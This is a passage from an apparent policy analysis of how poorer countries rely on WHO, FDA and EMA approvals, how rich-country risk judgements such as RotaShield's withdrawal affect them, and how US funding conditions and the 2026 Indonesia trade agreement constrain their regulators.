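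In both cases, WHO does not count the time it spends waiting for answers. If WHO decides it must inspect the factory, the application no longer qualifies for the faster route. WHO must also have invited that type of product. This rules out most medicines for chronic diseases, because prequalified products cover only about a tenth of WHO's list of essential medicines.

Under the old rules, a malaria tablet made in Accra and approved by Ghana's regulator still had to go through a full WHO assessment. Santos and Fletcher describe a 2022 review of two dozen products in which full assessments took 17 months on average and shorter ones took 6. By the end of 2024, WHO's own share of a full assessment took under 270 days for 76 per cent of medicines (WHO, 2024). Cutting that share to 120 days would help the tablet's manufacturer, but less than it might seem, because manufacturers' slow replies took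 up more than half of the assessment time for generics in the 2012 data. The new shortcut also applies only if Ghana approved the tablet after its regulator reached level 3, so products approved earlier still need a full assessment.

Companies that already file with the FDA or the EMA gain little, because WHO had long reviewed their products quickly. The 60-day route mainly helps companies in high-income countries whose regulators have recently joined the list. For African manufacturers, the important change is the 120-day pilot.

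### The African Medicines Agency

African governments could also rely on one another. Groups of neighbouring regulators have reviewed applications together for more than a decade. The largest southern African scheme, ZaZiBoNa, assessed 333 applications in its first ten years and took a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation, compared with 650 days (about 21 months) under some national procedures. Each country must still decide whether to register the medicine, and *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* finds that the time saved depends on how quickly each one acts on the joint review. In East and West Africa, companies must also apply separately to every country after that review.

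The African Union created the African Medicines Agency to coordinate this work across the continent. Governments adopted its treaty in 2019, and the agency began full operations in Kigali in October 2025. By October 2026, 34 of the union's 55 members had ratified the treaty (allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026)). That month the agency installed its technical committees and opened two centres, one to train regulators and the other to help local manufacturers bring products to market (allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026)).

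The African Medicines Agency can't yet do for Africa what the EMA's procedure does for Europe, where one application can lead to approval in every member state. Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that Africa can't sustain a pharmaceutical industry while every market has a separate path to approval, but that the agency will not replace national regulators. Funding also limits the agency, which needs an estimated $100 million for its first five years.

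A continental review could shorten the delay before companies apply in smaller countries, which faster national decisions don't affect. If one application counted in 34 countries, a company would have much less reason to leave the smaller ones until last. For that to work, governments would have to promise to act on the agency's opinions within a fixed time, as they do under WHO's procedure.

### What reliance costs

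A regulator with few staff has good reason to rely on foreign reviews. If its officials don't repeat the EMA's review of a drug, they can spend the time looking for counterfeits and tracking side effects, which no foreign agency will do for them. Patients also get the drug months or years earlier. Prequalification saves buyers an estimated $30 to $40 in purchasing costs for each dollar spent on the programme, according to an external review that Blaschke and colleagues cite.

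Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo accept most of this, but they object that the system still treats approval by a rich country or WHO as the only proof of quality. In 2020, Bangladesh licensed an oral cholera vaccine developed by Incepta, a Bangladeshi company. WHO will not consider it because it accepts vaccines only from countries whose regulator it rates as functional for vaccines, and Bangladesh's has not reached that standard. Of 14 African countries, only Egypt and South Africa had a regulator that met it, so most of the vaccine factories planned on the continent lack access to the donors who would be their main customers.

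Medicine makers in any country can apply for WHO prequalification, but approval by their home regulator counts for little with buyers. A Tanzanian company with a licence from a level 3 regulator still can't sell to the Global Fund without prequalification, and often can't sell to other African governments either. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo point out that this also gives countries less reason to build a good regulator. They want donors to accept products that level 3 and 4 regulators have approved, once WHO has done a 60-day check, starting with simple generics.

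The donors have reason to be cautious. A study that Ahonkhai and colleagues cite found serious gaps in the safety or quality data of most generic applications to WHO. Companies in India and China often met the higher standard when they applied in the United States, because they could earn more there. Donors who dropped the requirement might therefore get worse medicines from companies capable of making good ones. WHO adds that buyers find one standard simpler than a different specification from each regulator. A regulator might also be lenient with a factory that its own government is trying to promote.

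These reasons justified the rule when few regulators outside rich countries could do the job. They are weaker now that WHO has examined nine African regulators and found them capable. Accepting simple tablets from those nine, with spot checks by WHO, would test the proposal at modest risk. It would not help Bangladesh's vaccine, because the doubt there is about the regulator itself. Excluding Incepta is a drawback of this caution, but without the requirement buyers would have no competent inspector checking the product.

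Relying on a single central reviewer can also delay patients' access to medicines. WHO prequalified the first mpox vaccine only in September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America began using it and well after outbreaks had started in Africa. In such cases, a country whose regulator no longer does its own reviews has to wait or import the vaccine on an emergency basis.

Reliance also works less well when the reference regulator publishes too little. A national official needs to know that the tablets arriving at the port are the same as those the foreign regulator approved. In 2021, the Pan American Health Organization found that neither the FDA nor Health Canada published the full composition of generics or the addresses of the factories. Without this information, officials may have to repeat the review. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo suggest that the African Medicines Agency could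 obtain it for all its members, which would be easier than 55 separate agreements.

An official who adopts a foreign approval also accepts the foreign regulator's judgement that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the FDA makes that judgement for Americans. The European scheme that assessed lenacapavir avoids this problem by considering patients outside the EU, but in two decades it had produced favourable opinions on only 12 new products.

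## When a medicine is judged by the risks of rich-country patients

The FDA judges a vaccine by what it would do for Americans, and a regulator in India or Malawi has to judge it for its own population. If a disease kills hundreds of infants in one country for every one it kills in another, regulators can reasonably approve a vaccine in the first and refuse it in the second, even if the side effects are identical. A lower-income country can lose out if it copies the refusal, or if the refusal leads the manufacturer to stop making the vaccine.

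### The sum, worked for RotaShield

Counting only deaths, per 100,000 vaccinated infants:

net deaths averted = (M × E) − (H × F)

M is the number of infants who would die of the disease without the vaccine, and E is the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents. H is the number who suffer a serious side effect because of the vaccine, and F is the share of them who die. Of the four, M usually varies most between countries. F tends to be higher in poorer countries because fewer children reach a hospital in time.

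In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, made by the American company Wyeth, as the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By the following July doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The authorities suspended vaccination, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999. According to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, the vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, though estimates range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000.

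Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, put American rotavirus deaths at 20 to 60 a year. With about 4 million births, that is 0.5 to 1.5 deaths per 100,000 infants. For India, they cite a model in which a national programme with a vaccine only 50 per cent effective prevents 44,000 deaths a year. With about 27 million births, that is 163 deaths prevented per 100,000 infants.

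| Per 100,000 vaccinated infants | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine (M) | 0.5–1.5 | 326 |
| Share prevented (E) | 80% | 50% |
| Deaths prevented | 0.4–1.2 | 163 |
| Extra bowel obstructions (H) | 10 | 10 |
| Share of these that are fatal (F) | 1% | 25% |
| Deaths caused | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The Indian fatality rate is the upper figure for developing countries in *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*. The American rate is an assumption and may be too high, since *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases and no deaths. The Indian column also assumes that RotaShield would have worked about half as well as it should, but nobody had tested this in India.

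Even in the United States, RotaShield would have prevented more deaths than it caused. But American infants would have suffered 8 to 25 bowel obstructions for each death prevented, while in India the vaccine would have prevented 16 deaths for each obstruction. American officials had to decide how many healthy infants could be injured to prevent one death from a disease that their hospitals could usually treat. Bhan and Green call the American withdrawal prudent, although counting the hospital stays the vaccine prevented would make it more debatable.

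The Indian result is hard to overturn. Even if every child with an obstruction died without reaching a hospital, the vaccine would still prevent 16 deaths for each one it caused. If 25 per cent of obstructions were fatal, the vaccine would have to cause an obstruction in one infant in 150 before it caused as many deaths as it prevented.

### After the withdrawal

The American decision led to RotaShield's withdrawal worldwide, so no regulator in Africa or Asia got to weigh these figures. It also delayed planned research in developing countries. The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, had to run safety trials with more than 60,000 infants each, because a side effect as rare as RotaShield's would cause only about three extra cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants.

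The FDA licensed the new vaccines in 2006 and 2008. WHO recommended them for Europe and the Americas in 2006 and for all children in 2009 (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012, *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*). By July 2011, 24 countries had added a rotavirus vaccine to their national programmes, none of them low-income.

Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and use RotaShield in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. That is close to the upper limit. Rotavirus killed about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia, so a vaccine that prevented half of these deaths would have saved 2.5 million lives over ten years if every infant had received it from the start. Poor countries introduce new vaccines slowly and need funding for them, but reaching even a tenth of infants would have saved about 250,000 lives.

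The later vaccines cause fewer obstructions, about 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants in some countries. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) modelled their use in all 135 low- and middle-income countries. Three doses would prevent about 74,000 rotavirus deaths among the children born in one year and cause about 201 deaths from intussusception, a ratio of 369 to 1. With pessimistic assumptions about access to hospitals, the ratio was 168 to 1. An African study included in the analysis found no rise in cases in the week after the first dose, so the risk may be lower where rotavirus kills most.

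WHO has since used this kind of calculation to give different advice to different countries. Manufacturers recommend giving infants the first dose before 15 weeks of age and the last before 32 weeks, to limit the risk of intussusception. Many infants in poor countries reach a clinic later than that. WHO therefore advised countries to drop the age limits where late vaccination would prevent far more deaths than it would cause.

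### Depo-Provera and the dapivirine ring

A donor's policy was the obstacle for Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection that lasts three months and was made by the American company Upjohn. In 1978 the FDA refused to approve it for contraception, partly because it had caused breast tumours in beagles. The US Agency for International Development would not supply a contraceptive that lacked American approval, even to governments that had approved it themselves. Other donors did supply it. The FDA approved Depo-Provera as a contraceptive in 1992, after a WHO study of women found little or no overall increase in breast cancer.

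For a contraceptive, M is mainly the risk of dying from an unwanted pregnancy. In the 1980s about 10 American women died for every 100,000 births, compared with several hundred in much of Africa. American women could also easily get other contraceptives. An injection given four times a year was worth more to a woman who lived a day's walk from a clinic, or who had to hide contraception from her husband. The uncertain cancer risk could therefore justify refusing approval in the United States and still be worth taking elsewhere.

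The dapivirine ring is a more recent case. Women wear the silicone ring in the vagina for a month at a time, and it slowly releases a drug that protects against HIV. In one of its two large African trials, about 4.5 of every 100 women with a placebo ring became infected in a year, compared with 3.3 of every 100 with the real one. This protection is modest, but it would prevent about 1,200 infections a year among 100,000 women at the same risk. In 2020 the EMA gave a favourable opinion on the ring for use outside the EU. In the United States, the non-profit developer withdrew its application in December 2021 after the FDA indicated that approval was unlikely, given the other ways American women could protect themselves.

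Zimbabwe approved the ring in 2021. WHO's prequalification was "instrumental" in the speed of the review, according to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*. The FDA has not approved the ring, so an African government that had waited for its approval would still be unable to offer it.

The case for the ring also depends on what else is available. Lenacapavir injections protect far better, and as supplies grow, African regulators and donors may reasonably come to share the American view.

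### European opinions for patients elsewhere

The ring went through EU-Medicines for all (EU-M4all), the scheme the EMA later used to assess lenacapavir for use outside the EU. The scheme began in 2004 as Article 58 of an EU regulation. Before then, according to *The US Food and Drug Administration Provides a Pathway for Licensing Vaccines*, a company could seek an ordinary European licence, but the EU withdrew it if the product was not on sale in Europe for three years.

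A product must be for a disease that matters to public health in lower-income countries, and WHO helps decide whether it qualifies. The company submits the same kind of evidence as for a European licence, and the EMA applies the same scientific criteria. Experts from WHO and the countries concerned advise on the disease and how people there would use the product.

Companies rarely used the procedure at first, and only four products had entered it by about 2011, although reviews took two and a half months on average. *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* attributes this to a lack of incentives, since an opinion does not bring the right to sell in Europe, a tax break or a period of market exclusivity.

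Governments have made good use of the few opinions the EMA has issued. The first 11 led to 138 approvals in 90 countries outside the EU, with 75 of the approvals in Africa, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. One opinion was on fexinidazole, a treatment for sleeping sickness. Regulators from Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) took part in the assessment, and the DRC approved the drug six weeks after the EMA's opinion.

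*Trust Beyond Borders* questions how much independence a poorly staffed regulator keeps when it relies on agencies in rich countries. Under EU-M4all, the regulator's experts can at least influence the assessment, which they couldn't do if the regulator copied an ordinary European or American licence. But the procedure can't help if the company doesn't want to sell, so it would not have brought back RotaShield after Wyeth gave it up.

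### American conditions on vaccines for poorer countries

Since 2025 the United States has attached conditions to its funding to try to change which vaccines children in other countries receive. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the country would stop funding Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The United States had been providing about 13 per cent of Gavi's funding, and the cut would have cost it about $300 million a year, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. In January 2026 the US government told Gavi to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, if it wanted new money. The health department told NPR that it wanted to bring the poorest countries into line with American, Canadian and European standards (*U.S. ultimatum to vaccine group*, 2026).

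The vaccine preservative thimerosal has no established harm to weigh against its benefits. Decades of studies have found no link with autism, and a WHO committee found no evidence that it is toxic to infants in the amounts vaccines contain. The United States removed it from nearly all vaccines for young children in 2001 to protect public trust. It could do so at little cost because it can afford single-dose vials.

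Clinics in poorer countries often use ten-dose vials, and the preservative stops germs from growing in a vial after a health worker opens it. Think Global Health estimates that replacing every ten-dose vial with single doses would require three to four times as much cold storage. Manufacturers' daily output could fall by about 95 per cent unless they bought more vial-filling equipment. The poorest countries pay less than $0.20 a dose for many vaccines, so even a small increase in packaging costs matters.

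On 29 July 2026 the American government agreed to release $600 million that Congress had approved for Gavi for 2025 and 2026. According to the joint statement published by the health department, HHS, Gavi promised to "make every effort" to replace four groups of vaccines. The most important is the pentavalent vaccine, which protects against five diseases. Its replacement, the hexavalent vaccine, also protects against polio. The others protect against hepatitis B, pneumococcal disease and one type of meningitis. The statement gives no deadline.

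Thimerosal vaccines make up about 14 per cent of Gavi's range, and Gavi began supporting some of the replacements in 2023, before the dispute. Gavi told Sassmannshausen (2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*) that a shortage of money had slowed the change, and that any further change needed its board's approval and depended on supply, price and demand from countries. A Gavi board paper proposes speeding up the move to the hexavalent vaccine only if that vaccine costs about the same as the pentavalent and polio vaccines together.

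If Gavi keeps to that condition, children could gain protection at no extra cost. Vaccines without mercury can also come in multi-dose vials, since the preservative 2-phenoxyethanol has protected a four-dose pneumococcal vial since 2017. But Gavi could end up paying more per child to keep its American funding, and so vaccinate fewer children. It already has a budget shortfall of about $1.9 billion, according to The Pharma Letter's *USA to free up $600 million in withheld funding* (2026). Washington expects to regain its seat on Gavi's board and says future money will depend on how well Gavi carries out the reforms.

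### Is a separate verdict a double standard?

HHS defends its condition by saying that children in Africa, Asia and Latin America deserve "the same higher-quality, mercury-free vaccines" as Americans. Critics on the opposite political side had earlier made a similar objection to supplying Depo-Provera to poor countries, accusing companies and donors of sending poor women a drug that was not considered safe enough for Americans. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with stock it cannot sell at home has an obvious reason to claim that foreigners' needs are different.

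The reply is that fairness requires regulators to weigh every child's life equally, which can lead to different decisions in different countries. Keeping RotaShield out of India because of the American verdict would have meant ignoring the 163 deaths prevented per 100,000 infants. This argument can justify accepting side effects when the benefit outweighs them, but not a dirty factory or a weak batch, which add risk without preventing any more disease.

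Bhan and Green argue that a cheaper but slightly less safe vaccine may be ethically defensible if more children get it. Suppose a cheap vaccine caused obstructions at RotaShield's rate of 10 per 100,000 and an expensive one caused 2 per 100,000. With the Indian figures, the cheap one would save more lives overall if its price let the country vaccinate just over 1 per cent more infants. But donors could pay for the safer vaccine, and they can't call the extra risk necessary if they simply prefer not to pay.

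A cancelled trial in Guinea-Bissau shows where the appeal to local conditions fails. In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention awarded $1.6 million to the University of Southern Denmark for a study of 14,000 newborns, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau*. Half would get a hepatitis B vaccine soon after birth and half would not. The researchers wanted to test the vaccine's wider effects on health because earlier studies had raised questions about deaths. They pointed out that the country did not plan to offer the vaccine at birth until 2028.

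But nearly a fifth of the population has hepatitis B, and babies infected early are particularly likely to develop lasting disease. The high burden is a reason to vaccinate sooner, and WHO's representative called withholding a proven vaccine unethical. The government banned such trials in January 2026. Officials are now considering offering the vaccine at birth from early 2027.

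## Trade agreements that require partners to accept United States rules

Governments have made promises about medicines, food, data and telecoms equipment in return for lower American tariffs. These promises are much broader than Gavi's agreement to change a few vaccines in return for American money. By August 2026 the United States had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide by CCIA, an association of technology companies.

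Indonesia has the largest economy of the ten. In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced a 32 per cent tariff on its goods under a law meant for emergencies, and negotiators later lowered the rate to 19 per cent. The two governments signed their agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs. In late November neither country had ratified the deal, according to Winarto's *FACTBOX-Status of Asian Nations' Trade Talks with Trump* (2026). The agreement's clauses therefore don't bind Indonesia yet, but they show what the United States asks for when a partner has a lot to lose.

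### What Indonesia agreed to

The *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) has a main text of general obligations and a long annex of specific ones. Most of them fall on Indonesia. The United States promises the tariff rate and a zero-tariff quota for clothing and textiles. The size of the quota depends on how much American cotton and fibre the United States exports.

Indonesia must accept FDA approval of a medicine made in the United States as "sufficient evidence" that the medicine meets Indonesia's requirements for sale. It must also accept the FDA's latest inspection of an American factory if the inspectors found nothing objectionable. It may make companies renew a registration periodically only if it finds a significant problem with the product. The rules for medical devices are similar, and a low-risk device that needs no FDA clearance does not need Indonesian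 authorisation.

Under its trade agreement with the United States, Indonesia must admit cars built to American safety and emissions standards, let accredited American laboratories test phones and network equipment, and treat food that meets American safety rules as meeting its own. Where it has set no limit for a pesticide residue, it must use the American one. Other American goods that meet American or international standards can enter without further testing or certification. Indonesia must also exempt American cosmetics, medical devices and other manufactured goods from halal certification, a sensitive concession in a country where most people are Muslim.

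The article on agricultural biotechnology requires less of Indonesia, which doesn't have to approve any genetically modified crop but must keep rules based on science and risk, with an efficient approval process. If an American cargo contains traces of a variety that Indonesia hasn't approved, officials must handle the case without unnecessary delay and take into account any safety assessment by the United States or another country, but they could still turn the cargo away. Under the EU's zero-tolerance policy, the same traces would normally be enough to refuse the cargo, whatever American regulators had concluded.

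Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States requires it to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately under Indonesian law. The European Commission makes such a finding after examining a country's laws, courts and intelligence services, whereas Indonesia agreed to it in advance in exchange for a tariff rate. Indonesia also gave up the right to make payment companies process financial data inside the country, provided that its regulators have immediate and complete access to the records.

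Some clauses directly limit which technology a partner can choose. Indonesia may use only communications suppliers that don't compromise the security of its networks, including 5G, satellites and undersea cables, and must consult the United States about which suppliers don't meet this requirement. The clause names no company, but the United States has long objected to the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. If Indonesia excluded them, its operators would lose some of their cheapest options.

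Indonesia also agreed to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from selling what American firms are barred from selling. Its officials would have to block the re-export of goods under American controls, such as advanced AI chips, unless the exporter shows that the United States has authorised the sale or that no authorisation is needed. They would also share their export-control data with the United States. In return, the United States "may" consider this cooperation when it applies its own controls.

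The annex also commits Indonesia to particular technologies. Indonesia must carry out its plan to blend up to 5 per cent ethanol into transport fuel by 2028 and up to 10 per cent by 2030, and it may not block American ethanol. It must also work with the United States and Japan towards building small nuclear reactors, starting with engineering work for a project in West Kalimantan. The fuel targets were already Indonesian policy, but a later government that dropped them in favour of electric cars would now be breaking a trade agreement.

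### The drug regulator's authority

If the agreement is ratified, Indonesia's drug regulator, BPOM, could no longer refuse an American-made medicine because it found the evidence of benefit too weak. It would still issue the registrations and could still act if a medicine turned out to be harmful or badly made. BPOM says that it keeps full authority over which medicines people may buy, but that is true only until ratification. Under WHO's collaborative procedure, by contrast, a regulator sees the foreign assessment and can still refuse the medicine.

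This could matter when a medicine's risks differ between populations. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant that is common in Indonesia and very rare among people of European descent. The FDA approved the drug in 1968 and added a warning about the variant in 2007. BPOM could presumably require such a warning before the FDA does, because the clause covers evidence for approval, not labels, but it would have little power to keep the drug off the market while it investigated.

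The clause also covers only products made in the United States. Indonesia would not have to accept the FDA's decision on a generic from India, such as Dr. Reddy's lenacapavir injection, even though the FDA applies the same standards to it. The place of manufacture would not matter if the only aim were to avoid repeating good reviews.

### Data exclusivity

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine normally shows that its product contains the same active ingredient as the original and delivers it to the blood in the same way. The regulator then relies on the original company's clinical trials to conclude that the generic is safe and effective. Data exclusivity stops the regulator from relying on those trials for a fixed period, so the generic company must wait or pay for its own. Repeating the trials may be unethical because some patients would have to go without a treatment already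 known to work.

Indonesia agreed to at least five years of exclusivity for new medicines and ten for new farm chemicals, both counted from the product's approval in Indonesia. The protection applies even if the product has no patent there. If the FDA approved a medicine in 2027 and its maker registered it in Indonesia in 2030, a generic that relies on the original trials could not enter Indonesia until 2035, although the American five-year period would have ended in 2032.

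Jordan, which now also has an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, accepted similar terms when it joined the WTO and signed a free trade agreement with the United States in 2000. In 2007 the charity Oxfam examined 103 medicines that had been launched in Jordan since 2001 and had no patent there. At least 79 per cent had no generic competitor, and Oxfam blamed data exclusivity. Jordan's market is small, so some of these medicines might not have attracted a generic anyway.

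Supporters answer that exclusivity gives companies a reason to register new medicines in countries they would otherwise leave until last. The argument has some force, since late applications caused much of the delay in Africa. But exclusivity rewards companies by letting them charge more, which does little for patients who can't pay. A shorter period that began with the first approval anywhere would reward early registration without extending the wait when a company registers late.

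A footnote lets Indonesia take measures to protect public health under the WTO's 2001 declaration on medicines. Indonesia has authorised generic copies of patented HIV medicines since 2004, but each copy still needs approval from BPOM, the country's drug regulator. Without the footnote, data exclusivity could have blocked approval of a copy the government had already authorised.

The annex also requires Indonesia to join the 1991 version of the international convention on plant varieties within two years of the agreement's start. That version strengthens breeders' rights and allows farmers to save protected seed only within limits.

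### The other nine agreements

All ten agreements forbid measures that discriminate against American digital products, and most extend this to digital services. They differ more in how they treat a partner's digital trade agreements with other countries. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* sets out these clauses for every agreement except Jordan's.

| Partner | Digital deals with other countries | If the United States finds a breach | Latest reported status |
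|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Cambodia | Partner must consult Washington first if essential US interests are at stake | Action under US law | Not in force in early 2026 |
| Argentina, El Salvador | No clause | Action under US law | Not in force in early 2026 |
| Ecuador | No clause | Action under US law | Concluded by August 2026 |
| Guatemala | US may end the agreement and restore the 2025 tariff | Action under US law | Due to start in late July 2026 |
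| Taiwan | US may do the same over a deal with a "covered nation", such as China | Action under US law | Concluded by August 2026 |
| Bangladesh | US may do the same if consultations fail | US may restore the 2025 tariff on some or all goods | Unratified in November 2026 |
| Jordan | Not compared | Action under US law | Concluded by August 2026 |

Indonesia only has to "communicate" with Washington before it signs a sensitive digital agreement. But if it signs a new free trade agreement or other preferential economic deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail, the United States may end its own trade agreement with Indonesia and bring back the 2025 tariff. The text doesn't define essential interests, so Washington would decide what they are.

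The agreements have been slow to take effect. Both sides must first complete their legal procedures, and in early 2026 none of the first six agreements had entered into force, according to *The New Containment Doctrine*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Lopez (2026), in *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline*, expected Guatemala's agreement to start in late July. In October the country's business associations were still warning that it had to reform 20 laws to comply (Prensa Libre, *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU*, 2026).

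### What the Supreme Court's ruling changed

Several agreements include a threat to restore the 2025 tariffs, which no longer have a legal basis. The United States can still end an agreement, but so can its partner, with 30 days' notice in Indonesia's case. Washington has since regained some leverage through Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the government impose tariffs after it investigates a country and finds its practices unfair.

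New United States duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 trading partners took effect in July 2026 (Seow 2026, *US unveils new tariffs on 60 partners as Trump rebuilds trade agenda*). The stated reason was forced labour. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia, which had signed agreements, pay 10 per cent, while Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines, which had not, pay 12.5 per cent (Yusof 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). Economists told Yusof that Malaysia's advantage depends on keeping its reform promises.

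Indonesia exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025 (Antara News, *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal*, 2026). If the full rate had applied to every product, the difference between 32 and 19 per cent would have been worth about $4 billion a year. The 2.5-point difference between the two July rates is worth about $775 million, so by this measure the reward for signing fell by about four-fifths after the ruling. Both dollar figures overstate what Indonesian exporters stand to lose, because American importers bear part of a tariff and some goods are exempt.

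The pressure on trade partners may grow again. In November 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative, or USTR (2026), found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harms American commerce. The government proposed more tariffs but set no starting dates, according to AsiaOne's *Trump proposes new tariffs on 14 partners including Singapore, Malaysia and China* (2026). Bangladesh would face a tariff of up to 18 per cent, or 20 per cent if Washington is dissatisfied with its commitments. Cambodia's rate could rise from 18 to 25 per cent. India would pay 25 per cent, or 17 per cent if it reaches a final agreement.

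American officials have told Indonesia to expect a tariff rate in line with its agreement, which would be 19 per cent, nearly double the current rate. The agreement also leaves both sides free to impose further tariffs against unfair trade or for national security. *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that a trade agreement no longer makes relations with the United States predictable. Indonesia would be rewriting its laws in exchange for a tariff rate that the United States can change within months.

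### Mexico's maize dispute

Mexico also had to defend a technology rule under a trade agreement with the United States, in this case before an independent panel. In February 2023 its president banned genetically modified maize in dough and tortillas and told officials to replace it gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States challenged both measures under its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which requires each country to base food safety rules on international standards or a proper risk assessment.

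On 20 December 2024 the three-member panel upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had not carried out a risk assessment that met the agreement's requirements and that its measures restricted trade more than necessary. The panel accepted that Mexico was sincerely worried about health and its native maize, and suggested that Mexico address these concerns through a scientific assessment. Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025.

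The ruling concerned maize that Mexico imports. Mexico buys about $5 billion worth a year from the United States, mostly yellow maize for livestock. The ruling did not require Mexican farmers to plant genetically modified seed, and in March 2025 Mexico added a ban on planting it to its constitution. The agreement therefore prevents Mexico from refusing imports without scientific evidence but lets it keep the technology out of its own fields.

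Indonesia would have weaker protection in a dispute like Mexico's because its agreement provides for no panel. If the United States "considers" that Indonesia has broken a promise, it should consult when practicable and may then act under its own law. The United States could therefore decide for itself whether an Indonesian rule rests on science. Indonesia could formally do the same to the United States, but its tariffs would harm the American economy far less than American tariffs would harm Indonesia's.

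### Between Brussels and Washington

Indonesia also expects its trade agreement with the EU to take effect in January 2027 (Antara News, *Indonesia-EU trade pact targeted to take effect in Jan. 2027*, 2026). Many US and EU demands are compatible. For example, a country can accept both FDA and EMA approvals, or admit cars built to either American or European standards. The demands conflict when one partner wants something banned or restricted and the other wants it allowed.

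Food names are the simplest example. European law protects traditional names such as feta, even against products whose labels evoke them, and the EU seeks protection for such names in its trade agreements. Indonesia has promised the United States that it will not stop others from using a term because it evokes a protected name, or restrict American exports for using listed cheese and meat terms. It has also promised not to adopt unscientific or discriminatory food rules that disadvantage American exports, whether on its own or through agreements with other countries.

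The European Commission recognises only certified American companies as adequately protecting personal data. If Indonesia treated the whole United States as adequate, it would weaken any future application for a European adequacy decision. Argentina already has such a decision, but in November 2025 it agreed to recognise the whole United States as adequate. It may need separate rules for data from Europe, as Japan has.

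Exporters would bear the cost of accepting American rules on genetically modified crops. If Indonesia lets in American soybeans with traces of a variety that the EU hasn't authorised, an Indonesian soy sauce maker that sells to Europe will have to buy its beans separately and prove where they came from.

CSIS sees the digital clauses as an attempt to contain the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules to other countries. The EU's Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms open up to competitors, and most of the companies it covers are American. A government that copied the act could be accused of discriminating against American firms. The agreements leave unclear whether a rule that is neutral on paper but mostly affects those firms counts as discrimination. Only Malaysia's agreement has a footnote confirming the country's right to regulate in the public interest.

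Larger economies have resisted. In July 2025 the United States opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's trade practices. Brazil's government still sent a similar bill to its Congress that September, and had not withdrawn it by early 2026. Brazil has a large digital market and strong domestic support for the bill. By contrast, Cambodia and El Salvador have not written such a law, and they have more to lose from tariffs than from agreeing not to pass one.

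Indonesia's choice of trade partners may provoke a dispute with the United States sooner than its digital laws do. In July 2026 Indonesia's state news agency reported that ratifying a free trade agreement with the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc led by Russia, would open a $3 trillion market (Antara News, *Indonesia-EAEU FTA opens US$3 trillion market for local products*, 2026). The United States could call that agreement a threat to its essential interests. Indonesia could reply that the American agreement's clause on such threats covers only new bilateral agreements, and that this one is with five countries and predates the American agreement's entry into force.

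### Needless tests and the right to regulate

The best argument for these agreements is that they remove work that protects nobody. A laboratory in Jakarta learns little by repeating an American safety test on the same phone, and skipping the repeated test would get more products to buyers sooner. The Business Software Alliance, an American software industry group, says the Indonesian deal "expands access to digital services and supports the adoption of technology", in praise that USTR published.

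This argument is convincing for phones, most medical devices and many medicines, but it would be more so if the clauses applied to every product of equal quality. An Indonesian hospital gains a faster route to an American scanner but not to a Japanese one that meets equivalent standards. CFR notes that the American deal with the United Kingdom treats addressing regulatory barriers as a shared task, while the deal with Indonesia expects Indonesia to do the adjusting. It calls this approach untypical of earlier American trade agreements.

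The duplicate-testing argument does not apply to data exclusivity, which can force a generic drug company to repeat trials whose results regulators already have. It also does not apply to the screening of network suppliers or the clause on third countries, which limit which sellers Indonesia can buy from.

Critics can also overstate how firmly the agreements bind governments. Indonesia can leave its agreement with a month's notice. At the July rates, losing its advantage over non-signatories would cost at most $775 million a year, about 0.05 per cent of its national income, though a new round of tariffs could raise that sharply. An Indonesian government that found a promise harmful could therefore afford to break it under present conditions. Undoing the effects of a promise it had already kept would be harder, for example if it had rebuilt a phone network without Chinese equipment or if no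 company had developed a generic medicine.

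## United States export controls on AI chips

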